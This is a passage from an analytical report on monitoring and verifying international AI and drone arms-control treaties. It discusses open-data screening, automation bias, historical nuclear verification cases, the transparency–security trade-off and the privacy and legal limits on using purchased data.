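Better detection could backfire. A state that discovers it is about to be exposed might pause or give up its programme, but it might also rush to finish. Building a nuclear bomb takes a long time even in a rush, whereas a state with a depot full of lawful drones could load the forbidden software in days.

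### When missing data is a warning

Closing a database can itself attract attention, as Bellingcat showed by detecting Europe's image delays from their timing alone. A monitor should infer less from a closure if innocent states often close databases too. Suppose a monitor puts the chance that a state is cheating at 10 per cent, and half of cheating states close their trade records. If only 10 per cent of honest states close theirs, a closure raises the chance to 36 per cent. If 40 per cent of honest states do, because of wars, privacy laws or trade disputes, it rises only to 12 per cent.

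Recent closures suggest that the weaker inference is often right. A closure is more telling if it covers only one industry or one town and the state gives no reason. A state can also let its records thin out gradually, so that no single month looks unusual.

Taken together, the replies are worth much more for some sources than for others:

| Source | Cheap ways to defeat it | Best reply | Value of the reply |
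|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and shipping records | Close them; buy parts at home | Trading partners' records; radar images of ships | Good for imports, none for domestic purchases |
| Company registers | Restrict access; use directors in name only | Older copies; foreign bank or court records | Weak, because few outsiders hold the same facts |
| Public purchase notices | Order in secret | Suppliers' own announcements; a sudden fall in notices | Weak, because secrecy costs the buyer little |
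| Social media, job adverts and papers | Silence the staff; flood the web with inventions | Trace each item to its origin and check the place | Fair against forgeries, weak against silence |
| Satellite images | Work inside existing buildings; press suppliers to withhold | Other countries' satellites; several kinds of sensor | Strong for large new sites, weak for workshops and software |

Negotiators could improve the first three rows. A treaty could require its parties to keep customs data, company registers and ordinary purchase notices open, much as earlier treaties protected spy satellites from interference. Closing them would then itself be a breach, and monitors would not have to guess why a party had done it. But states would want exceptions for privacy and national security, and a violator would use the national security exception to hide its forbidden orders.

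## From an alert to an accusation

Suppose the screening software flags one of the trading companies that bought small AI computers for the secret drone plant, giving an analyst a company name and a score. Before a government can accuse the state of breaking the treaty, several people have to handle the case, and most of them need something the software did not produce.

| Step | Who decides | What they need |
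|---|---|---|
| Review | An analyst | The original records, and no ordinary explanation that fits them equally well |
| Corroboration | Specialists in other fields, such as drone engineers and image readers | A second source that does not derive from the first |
| Request for explanation | Diplomats of the monitoring state or officials of a treaty body | A question precise enough that a false answer can be checked |
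| Inspection | Whoever the treaty empowers, though the suspected state can still refuse at the gate | A named place, and something inspectors could find there that would settle the matter |
| Finding | The treaty's governing council, or each party for itself | Facts that match the treaty's wording |
| Response | Governments | A finding that their allies believe, and a measure worth its cost |

Later steps need stronger evidence because mistakes cost more. If acting on a true suspicion is worth *B* to a government, and acting on a false one costs it *C*, it should act only when the probability that the suspicion is true exceeds:

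*C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

In this example the values are invented, and *B* is always 20. If the harm from a mistaken private question is 1, diplomats can ask it when the suspicion has about a 5 per cent chance of being correct. The chance must be 20 per cent for an inspection if a fruitless one does a harm of 5, 50 per cent for a public accusation if a false one does a harm of 20, and 90 per cent for sanctions if imposing them on an innocent country does a harm of 180. By these thresholds, the raw flags in the earlier example, of which about 4 per cent were correct, would justify only more reading. The flags that remained after human review, of which 29 per cent were correct, would justify a private question or an inspection.

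### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In early 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminium alloy, each 81 millimetres across and 900 millimetres long. Such tubes can serve as rotors in centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and UN restrictions barred Iraq from importing them. The alert was sound because it concerned a real order for controlled goods by a state that had once had a secret nuclear programme.

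The US Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report on pre-war intelligence describes how the agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought them poorly suited to that use, and noted that Iraq had already made 81-millimetre rockets from tubes of the same kind. The CIA analysts answered that Iraq had specified finer tolerances than a rocket needs. The agencies' joint assessment of October 2002 treated the tubes as important evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and recorded the objections of the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau.

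Much of this doubt disappeared from public statements. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, mentioned the disagreement to the UN Security Council but argued that the tubes were for centrifuges. IAEA inspectors were back in Iraq by then, and Iraq had told them the tubes were for rockets. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, their director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything else.

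A presidential commission that reviewed the failure in 2005 blamed poor technical analysis, done without thorough knowledge of the weapons. Nobody had missed the order, so better screening software would not have helped. The errors came later, during review and corroboration. Analysts read Iraq's purchases of magnets and machine tools as confirmation, but those goods also had ordinary uses, so the purchases were ambiguous evidence, like the order itself.

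Suspicion about an order for AI computers could turn into an accusation in the same way. If a buyer specified boards that survive strong vibration, a reviewer who knows little about farming might conclude that they were for missiles, unaware that crop sprayers need them too. One safeguard is to record the best innocent explanation in the file, with the names of the specialists who favour it, and to require that both stay there until the case reaches a minister.

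### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea had frozen its plutonium reactor and related plants at Yongbyon, and a hidden replacement would have broken the deal. The press reported the suspicion that August. North Korea denied it and reportedly asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect the site. Washington refused to pay for access, though it announced food aid and a potato-growing project around the time the two sides agreed on access in March 1999.

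An American team visited in May and found a large, empty tunnel complex. The State Department announced in June that the site contained no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. The tunnels were also the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. The department added that North Korea could convert them for such a use with substantial modifications, and that the United States had no basis to conclude that the site violated the agreement. A second visit in May 2000 found nothing to change these conclusions.

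The inspection worked because North Korea could not easily have disguised halls built to hold a reactor, even though the nine months between the press reports and the visit gave it time to remove equipment. The same delay before inspecting a drone depot would make the inspection nearly worthless for enforcing an autonomy ban, because technicians could replace the software on every drone in far less time.

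The visit cleared only one site. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in 2010 North Korea showed an American scientist an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

A treaty can give its parties a right to such visits in advance, so that they needn't negotiate each one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party request a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another party's territory, but Baker and colleagues note that no party has ever used this right. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing embarrasses itself and invites a demand in return, so even a right that looks strong in the text may do little to advance a case.

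### When reviewers trust the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early measurement of it, from students doing a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event that the instruments showed, these students missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

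Experts are vulnerable too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of scans that the radiologists graded correctly.

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
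| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The study compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how well the same people would have done with no advice. Still, they were trained image readers doing their usual work, which is close to an analyst reviewing a satellite picture and a score. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a security task, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. Reviewers given a short training course could therefore do worse than reviewers given no training.

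The earlier calculation assumed that reviewers clear 90 per cent of innocent firms. If reviewers trusted the score and cleared only 45 per cent, about 55 innocent firms would stay on the list with the 4 violators, and precision would fall from 29 per cent to 7 per cent.

*As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, published by Arab News, gives a famous example of the opposite. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, declined to report a confirmed attack because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov checked the alarm against his own idea of what an attack would look like. Treaty monitors can make that habit routine by having analysts record a judgement before they see the score. Supervisors can also slip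 cases with known answers into the queue to measure how often reviewers accept false alarms.

### A score as evidence

If a foreign ministry were told only that one of its companies had scored 0.93, it could easily reply that the model was trained on American sanctions lists and so had flagged the kind of company that Americans already suspect. For the trade software described earlier, this would be partly true.

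Schörnig observes that even the programmer of a learning system often does not know which correlation it uses. He sees "explainable AI", meaning methods that show what a result depends on, as a way to build trust. But an explanation of the model's output is less useful to a rival than the evidence itself. Knowing that the score rose because of the director's name explains the alert, but another government can check the company register, the delivery address and a dated image of the new building without considering the software.

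Nuclear inspectors have had an advantage here. Fujimoto and Benz stress that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can independently check against objective standards. When inspectors used neutron measurements to tell Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles apart, both sides could examine the instrument and agree on what a reading meant. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) calls for AI tools that several parties can all trust, starting with an agreement on what those parties will share for inspection.

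Machine learning weakens that advantage even in nuclear work. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) studies how to estimate the yield of a very small nuclear test from the radiation it leaves. Its models would need support from other information, such as satellite images that narrow down when the test took place. According to the paper, training the models is the only part of the method that the verifying party fully controls. It is also the part that the accused state has most reason to distrust. The result would be far more persuasive if both sides could train their own models on the same measurements and reached the same answer.

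A monitor could publish its whole method. Outsiders could then test it, and an honest state could show why its crop-sprayer company set off an alarm. But violators would also learn which habits to change and which data sources to shut down or plant evidence in. As a compromise, the monitor could give independent testers the model and a sealed set of cases, and publish only the error rates. For any single accusation, though, it seems better to leave out the model's score and present the records it led to.

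Schörnig wants AI to support human inspectors, not replace them. He thinks autonomous verification is a long way off and should not even be the ultimate aim, partly because complex algorithms can hide manipulation or espionage. He suggests that multilateral teams in impartial international institutions could write the software, although someone would still have to verify the code. Human judgement can also fail badly, as it did with the aluminium tubes. The argument for keeping people in charge is that an inspector can ask a question nobody programmed, and a government can cross-examine an inspector.

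### Inspection by satellite

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) appears to take the opposite approach. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, was due to expire in February 2026, and Russia opposed further on-site inspections. The paper proposed an interim agreement that the two sides would verify by satellite, with help from AI.

The Federation of American Scientists explains that, under New START, the parties exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their weapons, and inspectors visited a limited number of sites to check the data. Morić and Korda would keep the exchanges and replace the visits with what they call *cooperative technical means*, in which each state helps the other observe its weapons. One state would choose a missile silo and a time, and the other would open the silo's door as a satellite passed. Bombers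 and mobile launchers would carry codes large enough to read from orbit. Crews would uncover the front of a chosen missile so that analysts could count the *re-entry vehicles*, the cones that can carry warheads.

AI plays a fairly small part in this. An algorithm would detect and count bombers in radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud, and then direct a sharper camera to read their codes. Another would compare the radar signal from a warhead store between passes and alert people to unusual changes. Hosts could cover the access roads with compacted sand, or lay metal chains across them, so that any lorry would leave a mark.

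The scheme would require the parties to reaffirm the old limits, resume data exchanges and notifications, avoid interfering with each other's satellites, and set up a body to settle technical disputes. Morić and Korda concede that satellites could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, that small-scale cheating would remain possible, and that their system would at first be less likely to catch violations than one with inspections. They also say it is unknown whether commercial images can show with high confidence that an open silo holds a missile.

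They cite an American government assessment of January 2025 as evidence that remote monitoring can work. Nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the government still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. This is encouraging, but the assessment drew on secret intelligence and years of earlier inspections as well as images.

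Some objections are much older than the proposal. According to a declassified paper from the NRO, the American spy satellite agency, some US arms control experts argued as early as 1965 that limits on missile launchers needed no on-site inspection. *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that confidence in satellites had led Washington to relax its standards, and noted that a later administration judged the verification terms of two treaties ineffective. A newer worry is that biased AI training data might distort how analysts interpret data on strategic weapons. Sara Al-Sayed is studying this at the Union of Concerned Scientists, according to the organization's *Sara Al-Sayed*.

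Morić and Korda's proposal conflicts with Schörnig's position less than it seems to, because inspectors would still read the images and judge what they mean, but without having to travel. The main difficulty in applying the method to AI limits is that it relies on objects looking different from above, and a lawful drone can look the same as a forbidden one.

### How the IAEA combines its sources

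The IAEA offers the most developed model of using open sources without relying on them. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* explains that the agency's safeguards exist to ensure that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. A state declares its nuclear material and sites. Inspectors check the declarations on the ground, and analysts compare them with satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and information from other governments. Wall's *Why Nuclear Inspections Start In Space* calls satellite imagery a cornerstone of nuclear monitoring and reports that inspectors want better systems.

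If an image shows a building that a state's declaration omits, the IAEA normally has to give the state a chance to explain before requesting access under the Additional Protocol. If the answers remain unsatisfactory, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, whose 35 member states decide whether the facts amount to non-compliance. The Board can refer the case to the Security Council.

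The people who gather the evidence therefore don't pass judgement. The Board's decisions are openly political and don't have to be unanimous. In June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The process can also be slow. An opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, the Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

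Open data gets most of its value in this arrangement from declarations. If a state has signed a list of its buildings, it has a duty to answer questions about any building missing from that list, which it would not have without a declaration. The declaration duty for training runs would create such a list, but the autonomy ban would not.

### Who should run the system

A single state can act fastest and can use its own secret intelligence, but the tubes affair shows how easily politics can shape its interpretation of the evidence. SIPRI noted in the 1980s that many states found it highly unsatisfactory that the few able to afford national technical means would use them unilaterally, and preferred an international approach.

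Two rivals could review alerts together through a joint body modeled on New START's consultative commission. Each could buy the same commercial images, run its own software and bring the results to a meeting. Morić and Korda point out that a government can show commercial images to its treaty partners and the public without revealing what its spy satellites can do. However, a joint body can deadlock because the accused state holds half the seats.

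An international agency would have more legitimacy, though it would take time to build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that a third country, Australia, provide verification for AI agreements. A third country might be ready sooner, but China would probably doubt the neutrality of an American ally.

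Civil society groups can investigate activities that governments would prefer not to examine. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. They could publish immediately because they had no secrets to protect or diplomacy to upset. But they had no right to ask China for an explanation, and no duty to withhold findings they were unsure of.

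The best arrangement for an AI treaty is probably an international technical staff that collects the data and asks the questions, with a council of states to make findings. Independent groups could send the staff leads and check its work. But no arrangement solves the problem of how to respond to a breach. China, Russia and the United States can each veto action in the Security Council, so if one of them breaks the treaty, the realistic responses are sanctions by other countries, matching the breach, or leaving the treaty. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, after Russia had denied for years that its missile broke the rules.

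### How much doubt a treaty can tolerate

Every accusation and every clean report in this process would leave some doubt. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon, Panda (2026) draws on nuclear history to argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The more a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to dismiss the worst possibilities, and uncertainty about a rival's abilities can encourage costly decisions. Panda and McKeon find that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

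If that is right, monitoring should be judged against having no monitoring, not against certainty. Suppose a government knows only that its rival might have anything from 0 to 100,000 forbidden drones. Cautious generals will prepare for 100,000. If monitoring narrows the range to between 0 and 20,000, the government still doesn't know whether its rival is complying, but its generals have 80,000 fewer drones to prepare for. Morić and Korda similarly think their satellites would narrow the gap between worst-case scenarios and a rival's actual strength, even if relations collapsed.

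States can also demand certainty as a tactic. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* observes that they have frequently made impossible verification demands to stall or kill negotiations. In early 1963, according to Daley, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept rather than scientific findings. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. New START's negotiators later settled on 18 inspections a year, which Morić and Korda call neither sacred nor immutable.

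*The Theory and the Technology of Verification* calls verification *adequate* if it convinces the parties that nobody can cheat in a militarily significant way without being detected in time to cancel the advantage. This standard is more useful than certainty, and it allows for many missed violations when cheating takes many acts. Scher and Thiergart apply the idea to software that would check how people use a model inside a monitored data centre. If the software catches 1 per cent of forbidden requests, and a violator needs to make 500, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99 per cent, provided the misses are independent.

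By that standard, the imagined rules can tolerate very different amounts of uncertainty. A cap on all armed drones could tolerate an uncertainty of 5,000 if each side lawfully held 200,000, because an extra 2.5 per cent would hardly change a war. The declaration duty could tolerate a missed run if one run gave no lasting lead, but not if it were meant to stop a rival from reaching a decisive capability first. The autonomy ban can tolerate very little uncertainty, because a large breach could be complete within days.

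## What the monitoring itself reveals

The financial cost of monitoring is the easiest of its drawbacks to estimate. On the earlier figures, the 45 analysts needed to screen a million firms would cost $9 million a year at $200,000 each, and one set of sharp satellite images of China would cost about $144 million. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) leaves such sums out of its model because they are typically negligible beside the cost of an arms race or a war. The model does include another drawback, the information that monitoring gives away.

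### Why a deal can fail when both sides want it

Suppose two states would both save money by capping their armed drones. Each needs to see enough of the other's depots to be confident the other isn't cheating. But an inspector who counts the drones in a depot also learns how well it is guarded and how few spare batteries it holds. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

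In what they call a *closed deal*, each side relies on what it can observe without the other's help. In an *open deal*, the monitored state cooperates, for example by admitting inspectors. Apart from a discount for delay, a closed deal is possible when:

(*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

*p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and *t* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by having a deal, *G* is what a cheat gains by arming successfully, and *k* is what the attempt costs. The left-hand side is the reward for complying, multiplied by the chance that a cheat loses it. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating.

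If *S* is 10, *G* is 35, *k* is 1 and *p* is 20 per cent, monitors need at least a 50 per cent chance of detection. If *p* rises to 30 per cent and nothing else changes, they need 93 per cent. A state that could load forbidden software onto stored drones within days would have a high *p*, so observation from outside would have to be nearly perfect.

When outside observation can't detect enough cheating, the states need a deal that allows inspections, and the trade-off limits how much access is safe for the host. If inspections must catch at least 80 per cent of cheating to deter it, but the host feels unsafe with any access that catches more than 60 per cent, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this limit a deal would always be possible in their model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could allow enough access to make detection certain.

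Their model assumes that monitors can miss violations but never raise false alarms. In the earlier example, however, about 96 per cent of the screening software's flags were wrong. False alarms would put honest states at risk of punishment too, which makes agreement harder than the model implies.

### Iraq, Britain and the missile treaty

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The security office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections could have verified disarmament without exposing Saddam to his enemies, Iraq would have accepted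 them in full and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is hard to establish, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended and Washington might still have wanted Saddam gone.

A state may also want to hide how little it has. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would reveal that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. France might then have concluded that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless. A state with plenty of drones but no spare motors would have a similar reason to keep monitors away from its purchase records.

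Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles found a way to limit what inspections would reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. The later plan allowed access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

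Panda and McKeon, by contrast, see politics as the main obstacle to strong verification. Coe and Vaynman reply that sceptics at home can block a deal because any inspection strict enough to satisfy them would be unsafe to accept. But their account of the missile treaty shows that judgements about safety can themselves be political. Soviet leaders dropped their objections partly because they decided the army was protecting its own incompetence more than any military secret.

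### When new technology helps

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that a new technology's effect on the trade-off depends on what it can observe without consent, what it helps states hide, and whether its user has *demonstrable control*. This means that the user can limit what the technology collects and prove this to the other side. Such control is easier with a mounted camera, which can have a fixed view and resolution, than with a human inspector, who can turn their head and will remember things the host cannot discover by confiscating their notes.

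The table applies her conditions to machine learning on bulk open data.

| What changes | Effect on agreements | Machine learning on bulk open data |
|---|---|---|
| Observation without consent | Better observation makes closed deals easier | Helps to find large sites and bulk purchases, but can fail unpredictably |
| Demonstrable control | More control makes open deals safer | Very little, because a state cannot easily prove what else it has asked the software to find |
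| Hiding violations | Easier hiding means that monitors need more access | Helps violators to test camouflage and invent records |
| Hiding other secrets | Easier hiding makes inspections less risky | False records may help, but combining sources can expose what no single record reveals |

Vaynman judges that AI makes agreements less likely overall, but she expects it to make closed deals easier because it improves monitoring that needs no consent. Her pessimism is mostly about AI in cooperative monitoring, where the host cannot tell what the other side's software might extract from an apparently harmless detail. She recommends that governments use what public, non-intrusive tools can show to judge whether a deal is verifiable. The proposal to use open data follows that advice.

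She wrote before language models could read a rival's company filings and job adverts in bulk. That ability strengthens both halves of her argument.

### A supplier map is also a target list

Sometimes the evidence of compliance is the same information a state wants to keep secret, and no adjustment to the monitoring tool can fix this. Vaynman's example is an agreement that requires states to reveal where their military bases are, which gives each side a list of targets for a future war.

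A system for checking a drone cap would have the same problem. Suppose its software traces parts to 40 assembly plants and finds that they all buy their flight controllers from the same three makers. A treaty official needs only an estimate of how many drones the plants could build, but a military planner would want the three makers' addresses, because destroying their factories could stop production at all 40 plants. The trade searches described earlier are especially good at finding such suppliers because they rank companies by how many suspect buyers each one serves.

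Lawfare warns of a similar use of commercial data, which hostile states could buy to profile European officials and learn about Europe's defence industry.

An international agency could keep the names to itself and tell the parties only whether production appeared to exceed the cap. This would protect information that states had given the agency in confidence. It would do much less to protect what open records reveal, because either state could buy the same records and draw the map itself.

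### Daley's feedback loop

In August 2026 Daley argued that these problems make each other worse in the case of AI. Better software is more likely to detect a forbidden training run, but it also allows *collateral inference*, the discovery of secrets from data supplied to prove compliance. A state that fears this will supply less data. The gaps leave more doubt, which opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter proof. That requires more access, which renews the fear of spying.

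His reference case would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed, and a joint technical body would compare them with chip inventories. The case assumes that both countries value warning of each other's progress. If the country that was ahead expected even a short lead to bring lasting dominance, it would have little reason to join.

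If each data centre reported its total chip use every week, an undeclared 29-day run at a site with 100,000 chips might appear as four weeks of unusually heavy use. The same figures would also suggest when a laboratory starts its main experiments, how often its equipment fails and how much spare capacity the country could turn to military work. By adding job adverts and satellite images, an analyst might estimate when the next model would be ready.

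China might therefore offer quarterly totals instead. A 29-day run would then use just under a third of the site's quarterly capacity and could pass as ordinary work. The United States would ask for records of individual jobs, which reveal far more than the weekly totals.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes a technical version of the same difficulty. A verifier who reads a site's power use and checks only the numerical precision of its declared work remains unsure how much hidden work the site could be doing. Rerunning the declared work on the verifier's own hardware would reduce the doubt, but the verifier would need a copy of that work, which may be what the laboratory most wants to protect.

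So the loop is plausible in the reference case, but it is less clear whether it must continue until the deal collapses. Daley does not describe an agreement that failed because monitoring software improved, and the missile negotiators avoided a similar problem by using a sensor to answer one narrow question.

Daley wants AI monitoring to have a comparable property, which he calls *filterability*. The system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but he calls it conjecture that this could work against a hostile state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust. The design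 is schematic and doesn't address undeclared computing.

As Daley concedes, cooperative safeguards of this kind also cannot limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources, which would include open data.

Daley also proposes testing claims about evasion jointly, before negotiating positions harden. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. The method was real, but they tended to make the most generous assumptions about how easily a state could use it. Opponents of an AI agreement could make similar assumptions about distributed training. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test ban's verification system, but Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles.

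### Would a treaty add to the exposure?

Supporters of open-data monitoring can reply that it needs no consent and happens anyway. American researchers already read Chinese military purchase notices, and China can buy satellite images of American data centres. An agreement that relies only on such sources exposes nothing a rival could not already see. Vaynman argues that once anyone can buy a satellite picture of a base, inspectors who visit it no longer give away its location.

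The reply is sound as long as the monitored state can close its data. States have restricted customs records and company registers before, and a state that feared having its suppliers mapped could do so again. A treaty duty to keep those records open, as suggested earlier, would take away that defence, so the trade-off would return.

A declaration also exposes a state by giving its rivals training data. If a state lists 60 data centres, a rival gains 60 confirmed examples for training image-recognition software, which it could then use to search for military computing sites that the treaty does not cover. Monitors badly need such examples, so the list would be valuable to them even if no inspector ever visited.

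Monitoring probably reveals little extra about large data centres, which rivals can photograph regardless of the treaty. It reveals more when it uses parts records, which can show shortages and dependence on a few suppliers. Judged by exposure alone, the fifth premise, that the benefits of monitoring outweigh its drawbacks, looks sound for a declaration duty but more doubtful for a drone cap.

### The people in the data

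Monitoring exposes companies and individuals as well as states. The screening software in the earlier example flagged about 100 innocent firms. If each employs 50 people and reviewers look through the employees' public profiles, about 5,000 people come under scrutiny because their employer bought motors or advertised for engineers. If the suspicion leaked, a firm could lose its bank or its suppliers. The worker who posted the birthday photograph might face a worse danger, because their own government could treat the picture as a betrayal of military secrets.

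Researchers would attract attention too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes adapting the IAEA's systematic reading of scientific literature to look for banned AI research. It suggests that people who defy a ban might publish their results or organise events. Since such research needs relatively few chips, monitors would have to watch people more than buildings. Scientists doing lawful work in related fields might respond by publishing less.

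Data for sale can be much more intrusive than a public post. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, cites reporters who showed how easily a buyer can obtain 3.6 billion phone-location points covering millions of people, including soldiers and intelligence staff. A treaty monitor could use such data to see who travels to an unmarked plant every morning. This would be better evidence than a photograph of crates, but the same records could show where those people sleep, worship and see a doctor. CPJ, which defends journalists, quotes a warning that governments can use such data to learn whom reporters are meeting.

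A monitoring agency could limit the harm by starting with companies and buildings, and by deleting personal details once a reviewer had cleared a firm. The agency would lose some leads, but a state can easily suppress workers' posts, so they are a poor reason to scrutinize thousands of people.

### Legal limits in the United States

*How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may constrain monitoring before technical limits do. In the United States, however, the law leaves the government much freedom to buy data. The constitution's Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant before the government can force a phone company to hand over a person's location history, but agencies can often buy similar information from a data broker without one. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) was still urging Congress to close this "data broker loophole".

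In a speech in the Congressional Record (2026), a senator names the FBI, two immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon among the bodies that can use it. The senator also says that FBI Director Kash Patel had recently confirmed that the bureau was buying Americans' location data. According to Interface, Patel's predecessor testified in 2023 that the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising.

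The House passed a bill against such purchases in 2024, according to Demand Progress (2026), but it did not become law. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a new bill from Senator Wyden's office, includes a similar ban. It would stop the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers without a warrant, according to Representative Lofgren's office.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a separate power that lets agencies compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. It lapsed on 12 June 2026. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection has continued under a one-year certification that a court approved in March, and by 18 November Congress had not decided whether to renew the power through the annual defence bill. The proposed system would not depend on this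 power, because private messages are not open data.

In both debates, the proposed protections mainly cover Americans. They would do little for an engineer at a Chinese drone plant, so they would hardly restrict American monitoring of China. They would matter more if an agency used the same software to check American firms.

Another law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, limits monitoring in the opposite direction by barring data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China. SOFX reports that the Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to 13 brokers under the act in February 2026. The United States could therefore buy data about Chinese workers while forbidding American brokers to sell China the same kind of data about Americans. A reciprocal agreement would need either an exception to the act or a rule that neither side may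 use such data.

### Legal limits in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data even when people have posted it publicly. A company or research group that collects workers' posts needs a lawful reason and must limit how it uses them, with exceptions for research and journalism. The EU's AI Act also forbids building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet.

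A civil society group in Berlin could face stricter EU rules than an intelligence service doing the same search. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

National law often leaves gaps. According to Dietrich (2022), the rules on data that agencies obtain by compulsion or hacking are increasingly dense, while those on data they buy or find in public are looser. about:intel's *Wanted* (2026) reports that the German parliament's research service found no clear legal basis for intelligence agencies to use advertising data, and predicts that the next intelligence reform will leave the matter open. In Norway, which is outside the EU, the oversight committee judged the intelligence service's data purchases unlawful.

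Interface also surveyed oversight practitioners from eleven democracies. All but one delegation said nobody informs them when agencies sign new data contracts, and none had binding power to delay or block a contract. None reported auditing transfers of bought data to partners at home or abroad. The lack of audits would matter for a treaty body, which might receive bought data from several governments without knowing how they had obtained it.

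### What AI companies allow

A monitor that uses a commercial language model also has to follow the supplier's rules. Interface quotes an OpenAI contract term that bars the company's systems from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The term covers purchased personal data, so it is stricter than current American law on that point. It does not mention foreigners abroad, whom a treaty monitor would mostly be watching.

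OpenAI's general usage policy, as revised in October 2025, prohibited profiling people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and required the company's approval for intelligence work. The same month, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, some of whose users had asked for help designing tools to monitor social media. Anthropic has allowed selected government agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis since 2024, but has kept its ban on domestic surveillance. Both companies could therefore allow an approved American agency to use their models to search foreign posts for signs of a treaty breach.

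Campaigners object to this distinction between Americans and everyone else. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* argues that AI companies treat users outside the United States as acceptable collateral. *When algorithms go to war*, which Privacy International wrote with the Dutch peace group PAX, argues that technology companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal limits.

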